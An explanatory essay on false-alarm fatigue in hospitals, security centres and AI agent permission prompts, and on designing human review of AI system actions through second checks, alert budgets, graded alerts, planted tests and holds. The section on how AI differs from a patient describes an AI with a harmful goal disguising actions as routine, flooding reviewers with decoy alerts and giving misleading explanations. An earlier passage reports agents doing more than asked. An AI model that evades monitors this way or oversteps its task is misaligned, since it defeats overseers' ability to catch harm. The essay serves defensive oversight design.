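Companies use software to watch their networks for signs of an attack, and analysts in a security operations centre investigate its alerts. *99% false positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), cited in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026), is a well-known qualitative study of these analysts' views, so the figure in its title does not come from measuring PPV.

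The phrase "false positive" is as ambiguous here as "false alarm" is in hospitals. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a 2024 study whose title distinguishes true attacks, attack attempts and "benign triggers". A benign trigger, the equivalent of a nuisance alarm in a hospital, correctly reports an event that turns out to be harmless. For example, software may warn of hundreds of failed logins that an analyst traces to an employee's program still using an old password.

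Suppose a company gets 1,000 alerts in a day.

| What caused the alert | Alerts | Did the software report it correctly? | Was it an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker got in | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker tried and failed | 199 | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless activity that looked suspicious | 750 | Yes | No |
| The software misread the data | 50 | No | No |

These numbers are invented, but they show how much the definition matters. The share of "false" alerts is 5 per cent if the term covers only misread data, 80 per cent if it covers everything that was not an attack, and 99.9 per cent if only a successful attack counts as true. A better detector might eliminate the 50 errors, but it would also need information about what is normal in that company to eliminate the 750 harmless cases.

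Attacks, like hospital emergencies, are rare, and the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) names this as a main cause of alert fatigue. But it defines alert fatigue so broadly that a centre can have it just because too many alerts go uninvestigated, even if its analysts are attentive but too few. Measuring alert fatigue this way therefore can't show that false alerts made anyone less careful.

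*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes, as future work, an experiment that could test this directly. Its 40 participants would include 15 practitioners and 25 people standing in for analysts.

Security staff can also respond to false alerts by adding exclusions to the detection rules, so that the software ignores a particular program or account. *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that such exclusions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An attacker who uses an excluded program might then set off no alert, much as nobody at Massachusetts General Hospital heard the crisis alarm that someone had turned off. Measuring how quickly analysts answer alerts would not reveal such missed attacks.

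### Permission requests from AI agents

AI agents that write software can run commands on a user's computer, and many ask for permission first. Like an alarm, each request makes the user stop and check, usually for nothing, though it doesn't signal that anything is wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent.

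A high approval rate alone does not show careless review. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. One user reads every request and rejects 30: the 10 dangerous ones and 20 others because she wants those steps done differently. Another user also rejects 30, but chooses them at random without reading any.

| User | Dangerous requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate |
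|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Rejects at random | about 0.3 of 10 | about 30 of 990 | 97% |

Two users can approve requests at the same rate even though one catches every dangerous request and the other catches almost none. The difference is only visible to someone who knows which requests were dangerous.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, and interprets the contrast with single commands as a sign that users pay more attention to plans. That may be true, but users who reviewed both carefully would probably still reject plans more often, because most single commands are routine, while people can reject a plan because they want a different result.

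The company's experiment is more informative because it included a known danger. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

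The decline is what we would expect from alarm fatigue, and is the closest thing in these four fields to direct evidence that harmless requests weaken people's review of later ones. But testers who had answered more requests had also worked longer, so tiredness could explain part of the decline. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. Faster or less careful testers might also have reached 50 requests more often.

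Most of the failure also appeared early in a session. About 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command before many harmless requests could have worn them down. They may already have had the habit from their ordinary work. They also had less to lose from a mistake because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to support making the automated check the default, so an independent repeat of the experiment would be useful.

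*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an independent study of software practitioners, concludes that people may repeatedly approve an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Some participants described agents that did more than they were asked to do without exceeding their permissions. A user could check every command against those permissions and still miss this, because the problem is the combined effect of the commands.

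An approval request may also contain too little information for a good decision. Most approval requests in current products show a single line with the raw command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so the user would have to read the script to know what the command does.

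That study examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, about three quarters, the user had let the agent act without asking, so nobody was reviewing its actions. In 31, the approval request was uninformative (some reports had both problems). The study attributes the lack of review to the number of requests, which can reach hundreds in a session. The reports don't show how often the same settings caused no trouble, so they can't be used to estimate the risk of automatic approval.

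Many Claude Code users turn off some or all of its permission requests. Anthropic found that 25 per cent of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that almost half of active command-line users had written rules to allow certain commands automatically. Approval rates don't include the requests these users have turned off.

### When is the effect likely to be strong?

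False alerts probably do the most damage when the person reviewing them has little other evidence, checking takes effort, feedback is poor and other work is waiting. The table compares typical conditions for each group, but a nurse at the bedside or a controller in a busy tower may face quite different ones.

| Person | Evidence besides the alert | Effort to check | Feedback after ignoring it | Competing work |
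|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse outside the room | Knowledge of the patient, perhaps a remote screen | A walk to the bedside | Often quick | Other patients |
| Doctor prescribing a drug | The patient and the record | Seconds to minutes | Late or none | The rest of the visit |
| Air traffic controller | Continuous view of the traffic | Usually a glance | Within minutes | Other aircraft |
| Security analyst | Logs and other records | Often an investigation | Late or none | More alerts |
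| Programmer with an AI agent | The code and the request | Seconds, or longer for a hidden script | Late, unless something breaks | The programming task |

An alert competes with a person's work when it concerns something other than the task they are doing. Air traffic controllers are often busy, but separating aircraft is their main job, so a conflict alert concerns what they are already doing. A permission request interrupts a programmer who wants to finish something else. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's chart for another purpose.

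Seeing what happens after an alert can help people judge later ones, or make them careless. An air traffic controller soon sees whether two aircraft really were on course to collide, and can learn which kinds of alert to take seriously. A programmer who approves a risky command usually sees nothing go wrong, and each approval makes the next one feel safer. When nearly every alert is false, feedback can also teach people to ignore them all.

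People who doubt an alert can still respond well if checking it is quick, as it was for the students with the unreliable gauge alarm. If checking means reading a long script or tracing an employee's activity through several logs, people are more likely to decide from past experience alone.

Evidence independent of the alert probably protects controllers most, but it fails in the cases where they most need an alert. Wickens and colleagues found that when the paths of two aircraft made a conflict hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the absence of an alert but complied less with warnings. Wilson points out that slowly developing conflicts are hard to recognise at night, and the two aircraft near Washington collided at night.

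## How should human review be designed when most alerts are wrong?

Suppose a company runs an AI system that takes 1,000,000 actions a day, such as sending emails, changing files and making payments, and 10 of these actions are harmful. A detector checks every action and raises an alert for 99 per cent of the harmful ones and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and the detector is a very good one. But because harm is so rare, only about 10 of its 1,010 daily alerts, or 1 per cent, are true. At three minutes each, reviewing all the alerts takes about 50 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than six people.

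The company can reduce the alerts, help reviewers judge each one, or hold suspicious actions until someone has looked at them. Laboratory experiments support quick checking and alerts that show how likely they are to be true. Support for alert budgets, planted tests and automatic holds comes mostly from arithmetic and experience in other fields.

### Adding a second check

The company could add a second automatic check that looks only at the detector's alerts, much as a filter checks heart rhythm alarms. Suppose this check passes on 95 per cent of the true alerts and 5 per cent of the false ones. If its errors are independent of the detector's, about 59 alerts a day remain, 16 per cent of them true, and reviewing them takes three hours. Reviewers would see 94 per cent of the harmful actions instead of 99 per cent, so the company would miss about six every ten days, up from one.

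Independence is a strong assumption, because the check may wrongly flag 5 per cent of ordinary actions but a much larger share of those the detector has already wrongly flagged. For example, both could wrongly flag a nightly job that deletes thousands of temporary files as sabotage.

| Arrangement | Alerts a day | Share true | Review time | Harmful actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1,010 | 1.0% | 50 hours | 99% |
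| Check passes on 5% of false alerts (independent errors) | 59 | 16% | 3 hours | 94% |
| Check passes on 20% of false alerts | 209 | 4.5% | 10 hours | 94% |
| Check passes on 50% of false alerts | 509 | 1.8% | 25 hours | 94% |
| Check passes on all false alerts | 1,009 | 0.9% | 50 hours | 94% |

In the worst case, reviewers do as much work as before and see fewer of the harmful actions.

An action that the detector misses never reaches the second check, so in this arrangement it doesn't matter whether the second check would have missed it too. It would matter if the company instead ran a second detector on all million actions to find what the first one missed. A second detector that misses the same actions would find nothing new, and at a false positive rate of 5 per cent it would add about 50,000 false alerts a day.

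The company can measure how many errors the two systems share by running the second check on several hundred alerts that people have already reviewed and counting how many of the false ones it passes on. The systems should share fewer errors if they use different information, just as a pulse signal can show that the heart is beating when the ECG is misleading. For instance, one system could read the command while the other looks at what the command does in an isolated copy of the files. In hospitals, filters that act as a second check can remove most false alarms, but the errors that two AI checks share have to be measured for each pair.

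### Setting an alert budget

Suppose the company has two reviewers, who can each spend four hours a day on alerts. If each alert takes three minutes, they can review 160 a day. The detector alone would produce 1,010 a day, so the backlog would grow by about 42 hours of work every day. If they picked 160 alerts at random, they would see fewer than two of the ten true ones on average. If they reviewed all 1,010, they would have about 28 seconds for each.

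To set an alert budget, the company divides the reviewers' available hours by the time a careful review takes. It then adjusts its thresholds and checks until the alerts fit, leaving some slack because alerts come in bursts. The 59 alerts left by an independent second check fit easily. Reviewers could spend up to eight minutes on each, or use the spare time to review a sample of the alerts the check discarded.

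An alert budget limits how much reviewers have to check, but it doesn't reduce the number of harmful actions. If harmful actions doubled and the threshold rose automatically to keep the number of alerts constant, reviewers would notice nothing unusual. The company therefore also needs to track how many alerts the threshold suppresses, and to add reviewers or slow the AI system down if that number rises.

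Two findings support budgets, but only indirectly, because neither comes from a test of one. Philadelphia nurses with fewer patients responded faster to alarms, and extra work made students in a laboratory study ignore alarms.

### Making alerts quick to check

The best evidence on checking comes from *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), which reports four experiments with 256 people, mostly or entirely students. Participants played operators in a chemical plant. An automatic quality control checked about six containers a minute and showed a red light for 80 per cent of the faulty ones and 40 per cent of the good ones. Participants had to decide whether to send each container back for rework while also doing sums to order chemicals.

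The researchers varied how common faults were, creating groups in which 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the alarms were true. Participants gained two points for a right decision, lost two for a wrong one, and gained 1.5 for each correct order. They all practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each mistake, and then saw the alarm's actual record.

| Experiment | Participants | Way to check an alarm | Other tasks | Usual response when 10% of alarms were true |
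|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | None | One | Ignore it |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | One | Check it |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | One | Check it |
| 4 | 60 | Same as in experiment 2 | Two | Ignore it |

In the first experiment, 35 participants had alarms that were true half the time or less. Sixteen ignored more than 90 per cent of the alarms, another 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. Ignoring the alarms was a reasonable way to score points, since participants had no way to tell true ones from false ones.

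Letting participants check an alarm, which took eight seconds, almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. When only 10 per cent of alarms were true, participants checked nearly all the alarms and made the right decision 98 per cent of the time. The group whose alarms were 90 per cent true often obeyed them without checking and made the right decision only 87 per cent of the time.

Checking left participants less time for the other task. In the groups where at most half the alarms were true, they completed about 61 orders per session, compared with 75 when they could not check. They checked too much by the experiment's scoring, because eight seconds of ordering was worth roughly one point, while checking an alarm with a 10 per cent chance of being true gained only 0.4 points on average over ignoring it. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people mind missing a real fault more than acting needlessly,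 even when the penalties are equal.

Making the check take almost twice as long had little effect, and only 3 of the 60 participants in that experiment ignored more than 80 per cent of their alarms. Adding another task had a larger effect. When 10 per cent of alarms were true, participants went back to ignoring most alarms, but when 30 per cent were true, they still checked most of them.

This is good evidence that people keep checking unreliable alarms if checking is quick and they have time for it. The 59 alerts left by an independent second check, 16 per cent of them true, fall within the range the experiments covered, but the detector's 1,010 alerts, 1 per cent of them true, fall far outside it. The experiments also used a check that always gave the right answer, whereas someone reviewing an AI system's action may spend three minutes on it and still be unsure.

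An alert should therefore include the evidence a reviewer would otherwise have to look for: what the action changed, who asked for it, what the system had read beforehand, and whether anyone can undo it. If this cut the review time per alert from three minutes to one, reviewing all 1,010 would take 17 hours instead of 50.

### Alerts that state how likely they are to be true

A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, has several levels that differ in how often they are true. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, had 30 students steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while a screen to one side warned of engine trouble. Each student completed two half-hour sessions, each with 100 alarms, 18 of them true. In one session, all the alarms looked and sounded alike. In the other, 84 were yellow warnings, 4 of them true,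 and 16 were red danger signals, 14 of them true. The students knew these odds and responded to an alarm by looking up the engine readings.

| | Ungraded alarm | Graded alarm |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms answered | 56% | 80% |
| False alarms answered | 54% | 27% |

Without grades, students answered true and false alarms about equally often. Grading helped them find the true ones, especially when they were busy. But four true alarms were graded only yellow, and students answered about a quarter of the false yellow alarms. If they treated true yellow alarms the same way, they missed about three of the four.

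Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) tested whether more alert levels help further in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. They used the same simulated plant with 44 students, who had no way to check an alarm. In each group, 68 of 100 containers set off an alert, and about 29 of those 68 were faulty. Students could not tell true alerts from false ones at the same level, so their errors can be estimated from the published response rates.

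| Alert levels | Share true at each level | Alerts answered | Faulty containers missed after an alert (estimate) | Needless repairs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 43% | 38 of 68 | 13 | 22 |
| Two | 88%, 29% | 28 of 68 | 12 | 10 |
| Three | 88%, 50%, 18% | 29 of 68 | 9 | 9 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with each added alert level. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, and the difference in misses was small enough to be due to chance. With three levels, students answered only 1 of the 34 alerts at the lowest level, so they treated it almost like no alert. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that an ungraded alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked as well.

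Grading seems to help most when real problems are rare. In *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, Clark and Bustamante (2008) gave 40 students a similar flight task. When the probability of a malfunction was 10 per cent, grading raised the accuracy of their responses from 0.51 to 0.77. When it was 90 per cent, accuracy stayed at 0.50, because students answered nearly every alarm with or without grades.

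Grading and checking can also work together. In an experiment, *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) found that people did best with both a graded alarm and the option to check it. Checking improved their decisions about alarms whether or not the alarms were graded, but it took time from their other task only when they were ungraded. This advantage of grading may not hold when checking takes more effort, as *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, 2015) found no benefit from grading in that case.

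In the company's case, the second check could grade alerts instead of discarding them. It would label the 59 alerts it passes on "about 1 in 6 is harmful" and the other 950 "about 1 in 1,900 is harmful". Reviewers would start with the 59 and use any remaining time for the rest. The experiments suggest that reviewers would largely ignore the 950, so grading might catch little more than discarding would, but those alerts would remain available for a later investigation.

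The labels would need regular updating, because the odds that an alert is true depend on how common harmful actions are. If harmful actions fell from ten a day to one, only about 1 in 54 of the top-level alerts would be true, and a label that still read "1 in 6" would mislead reviewers.

### Who owns the thresholds, and what reviewers learn

Alerts that nobody needs can persist for decades, as the hospital alarms for extra heartbeats did. One way to prevent this is to give every detection rule a named owner with the authority to change or remove it. The owner sees how many alerts the rule produces and how many are true.

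Removing a rule is riskier than it may seem from the rule's record. Suppose one rule causes 400 of the company's false alerts each day, and none of its 12,000 alerts in 30 days was true. Removing it would save 20 hours of review a day. But a month with no true alerts is still consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with the rule catching an average of up to three harmful actions a month, as many as the detector misses now.

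A narrower change is safer. If most of the 400 alerts come from the nightly clean-up job, the owner can exempt that job for those folders only, and set an expiry date so that exemptions don't accumulate as they do in computer security rules.

The argument for giving alarms named owners comes from individual cases, such as the crisis alarm that an unknown person had turned off at Massachusetts General Hospital. These cases show why authority over alarms matters, but they don't compare units with and without named owners.

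Reviewers also need to learn what happened after their decisions. With the detector alone, someone who reviewed 80 alerts a day would see no true ones on 45 per cent of days, and could easily conclude that the alerts were worthless. With an independent second check, someone who reviewed 30 alerts a day would see no true ones on less than 1 per cent of days.

Participants in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues knew exactly how reliable the alarm was. Reviewers who never learn which alerts were true may behave quite differently. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* proposes that feedback could help people who rely too little on an alarm because they distrust it or overrate their own judgement. But feedback on approved actions is often late or missing.

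### How an AI system differs from a patient

A nurse who doubts an alarm can look at the patient, but a person reviewing an alert about an AI system has only records, such as commands, messages and changed files. If those records include the system's own explanation of its actions, the explanation may be wrong in the same way as the actions.

A loose electrode produces false alarms by accident, but an AI system with a harmful goal, or an attacker who controlled it, could deliberately choose actions that look routine. A check that catches 95 per cent of harmful actions in ordinary tests might catch only half of disguised ones. An attacker could also use up the reviewers' time by setting off hundreds of harmless alerts before taking the harmful action. Reviewers therefore need evidence that the AI system can't edit, such as logs kept by a separate program.

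The company's reviewers also have too many actions to check the ones without an alert, as people do when they doubt an alarm system's silence. In the chemical plant, when the share of green lights that were right fell from 98 to 93 per cent, participants began to check about 40 per cent of them. Wiczorek and Meyer also found that people re-checked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues, even when both were right equally often. Checking the company's 999,000 actions without an alert would take about 50,000 hours a day.

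Unlike staff on a ward, reviewers of software alerts can repeat an action in an isolated copy of the system, group hundreds of identical alerts and judge them together, or stop an action before it takes effect.

### Planting test cases

Since real harm is rare and hard to recognise, a company can insert harmful test cases and count how many its reviewers miss. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Researchers used the same idea when they staged cardiac emergencies in an American hospital, as did Anthropic when it showed testers a dangerous command, which most of them approved.

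Random sampling can't replace planted cases. The detector misses one harmful action every ten days. If reviewers checked 100 random actions that raised no alert every day, they would find one of these misses about once every 270 years, on average. Sampling works better for the alerts that the second check discards, where reviewing 100 a day would find a harmful action about every 19 days.

Staging a harmful action in an isolated environment tests whether the detector notices it, while planting a fake alert in the reviewers' queue tests only the reviewers. Two fake alerts a day would give the company 60 results in a month. If reviewers caught 54 of them, their true success rate on such alerts could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 95 per cent, so a month's results are too few to rank individual reviewers.

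Planted cases could also counter the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more of what they rarely see. But they have several drawbacks:

- They take up review time.
- They show only how well reviewers catch the kinds of harm that the testers thought of.
- Reviewers may learn to recognise them, and then do better on tests than on real cases.
- A reviewer who suspects that an alarming case is a test may respond to a real one without urgency, so the tests themselves can have a cry-wolf effect.

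A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted case, so the company also has to count how many harmless actions each reviewer rejects. Telling reviewers immediately that a case was a test, and whether they caught it, would give them some of the feedback that real cases seldom provide.

Staged cases have exposed serious failures in hospitals and software work, which is good evidence that they work as a measurement. It is much less certain that they make reviewers better at catching real harm.

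### Holding an action until someone has looked

A company can often pause an AI system's action, whereas a nurse can't pause a falling heart rate. A payment or a deletion can wait an hour with little harm. The decision to hold an action, like the decision to sound an alarm, depends on how the harm it could prevent compares with the harm of a false alert. Only about 1 per cent of the detector's alerts are true, so holding every flagged action is worthwhile only if the harm prevented is at least about 100 times as great as the harm of delaying a harmless action. For alerts that an independent second check passes on, it has to be only about five times as great. If the company held only those actions, it would delay about 50 harmless ones a day out of a million.

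A hold also makes slow review less dangerous, because the harm can't happen while the alert is waiting. But the company has to decide what happens if nobody reviews the alert. If the action goes ahead after two hours, a backlog means that it happens late and still unreviewed. If the system cancels the action instead, the backlog costs money but the harm is prevented.

Some actions are dangerous to interrupt. For example, stopping halfway through a transfer between two databases could leave both wrong. Holds should therefore come before an action begins or at a point where stopping is safe. They should also be rare enough that people tolerate them, since many users of AI agents already turn off permission requests.

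Manzey and colleagues also recommend requiring people to respond to every alarm when nobody can check it and a miss would be far worse than a needless response, as airline pilots must with collision-avoidance systems. When most alarms are true and nobody can check them, they recommend automating the response. They did not test either policy, so the case for holds rests on how the harm of a miss compares with the harm of a needless response in each situation.

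### What to measure

The number of alerts reviewed is easy to count but is a poor measure of safety. One team might review all 1,010 alerts in a hurry and recognise half of the true ones, while another reviews only the 59 left by the second check and recognises 90 per cent of the true ones among them.

| | Detector alone, hurried review | With second check, careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed a day | 1,010 | 59 |
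| Harmful actions among them | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Share of these that reviewers recognise | 50% | 90% |
| Harmful actions recognised | 5.0 | 8.5 |

The hurried team reviews 17 times as many alerts but recognises far fewer harmful actions. The recognition rates are invented, but the second check would be worthwhile even with a smaller difference between the teams. If hurried reviewers recognised 80 per cent of the true alerts, careful ones would need to recognise just over 84 per cent to make up for the harmful actions that the second check discards.

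Two measures matter most. The first is the share of harmful actions that nobody stops, whether the detector, the second check or the reviewer missed them. The company can estimate this share from planted cases and later incidents. The second is the time from a harmful action to the response that stops it or limits the damage. This time should include any wait before review, so an alert that sits in a queue for three hours and then takes a reviewer two minutes counts as more than three hours. The company should also report the slowest tenth of responses, since a good median can hide a few very long delays.

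Research on hospital alarms and AI agents shows that neither a drop in the number of alerts nor reviewers' approval rates can replace these measures.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design the AI systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, online version including the 2026 amendments). The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it.

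As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's updated briefing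 *AI Act* (2025).

Article 14 sets no limit on false alerts, no minimum review time and no maximum share of missed harm. A company whose daily alerts take 50 hours to review, but whose reviewers have only eight hours a day, would struggle to call its oversight effective, but it would not breach any numerical limit in the article.

The article also names only automation bias, which is too much trust in an AI system. It does not name the cry-wolf effect, which is too little trust in warnings about the system. In the company's case, both lead a reviewer to approve a harmful action. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The same concern applies to the cry-wolf effect, since the organisation that uses the system usually decides how many reviewers there are and what other work they do.

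The requirements are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This second human check also depends on the reviewers making independent errors. If both see the system's confidence score before comparing the faces, a misleading score could sway them both.
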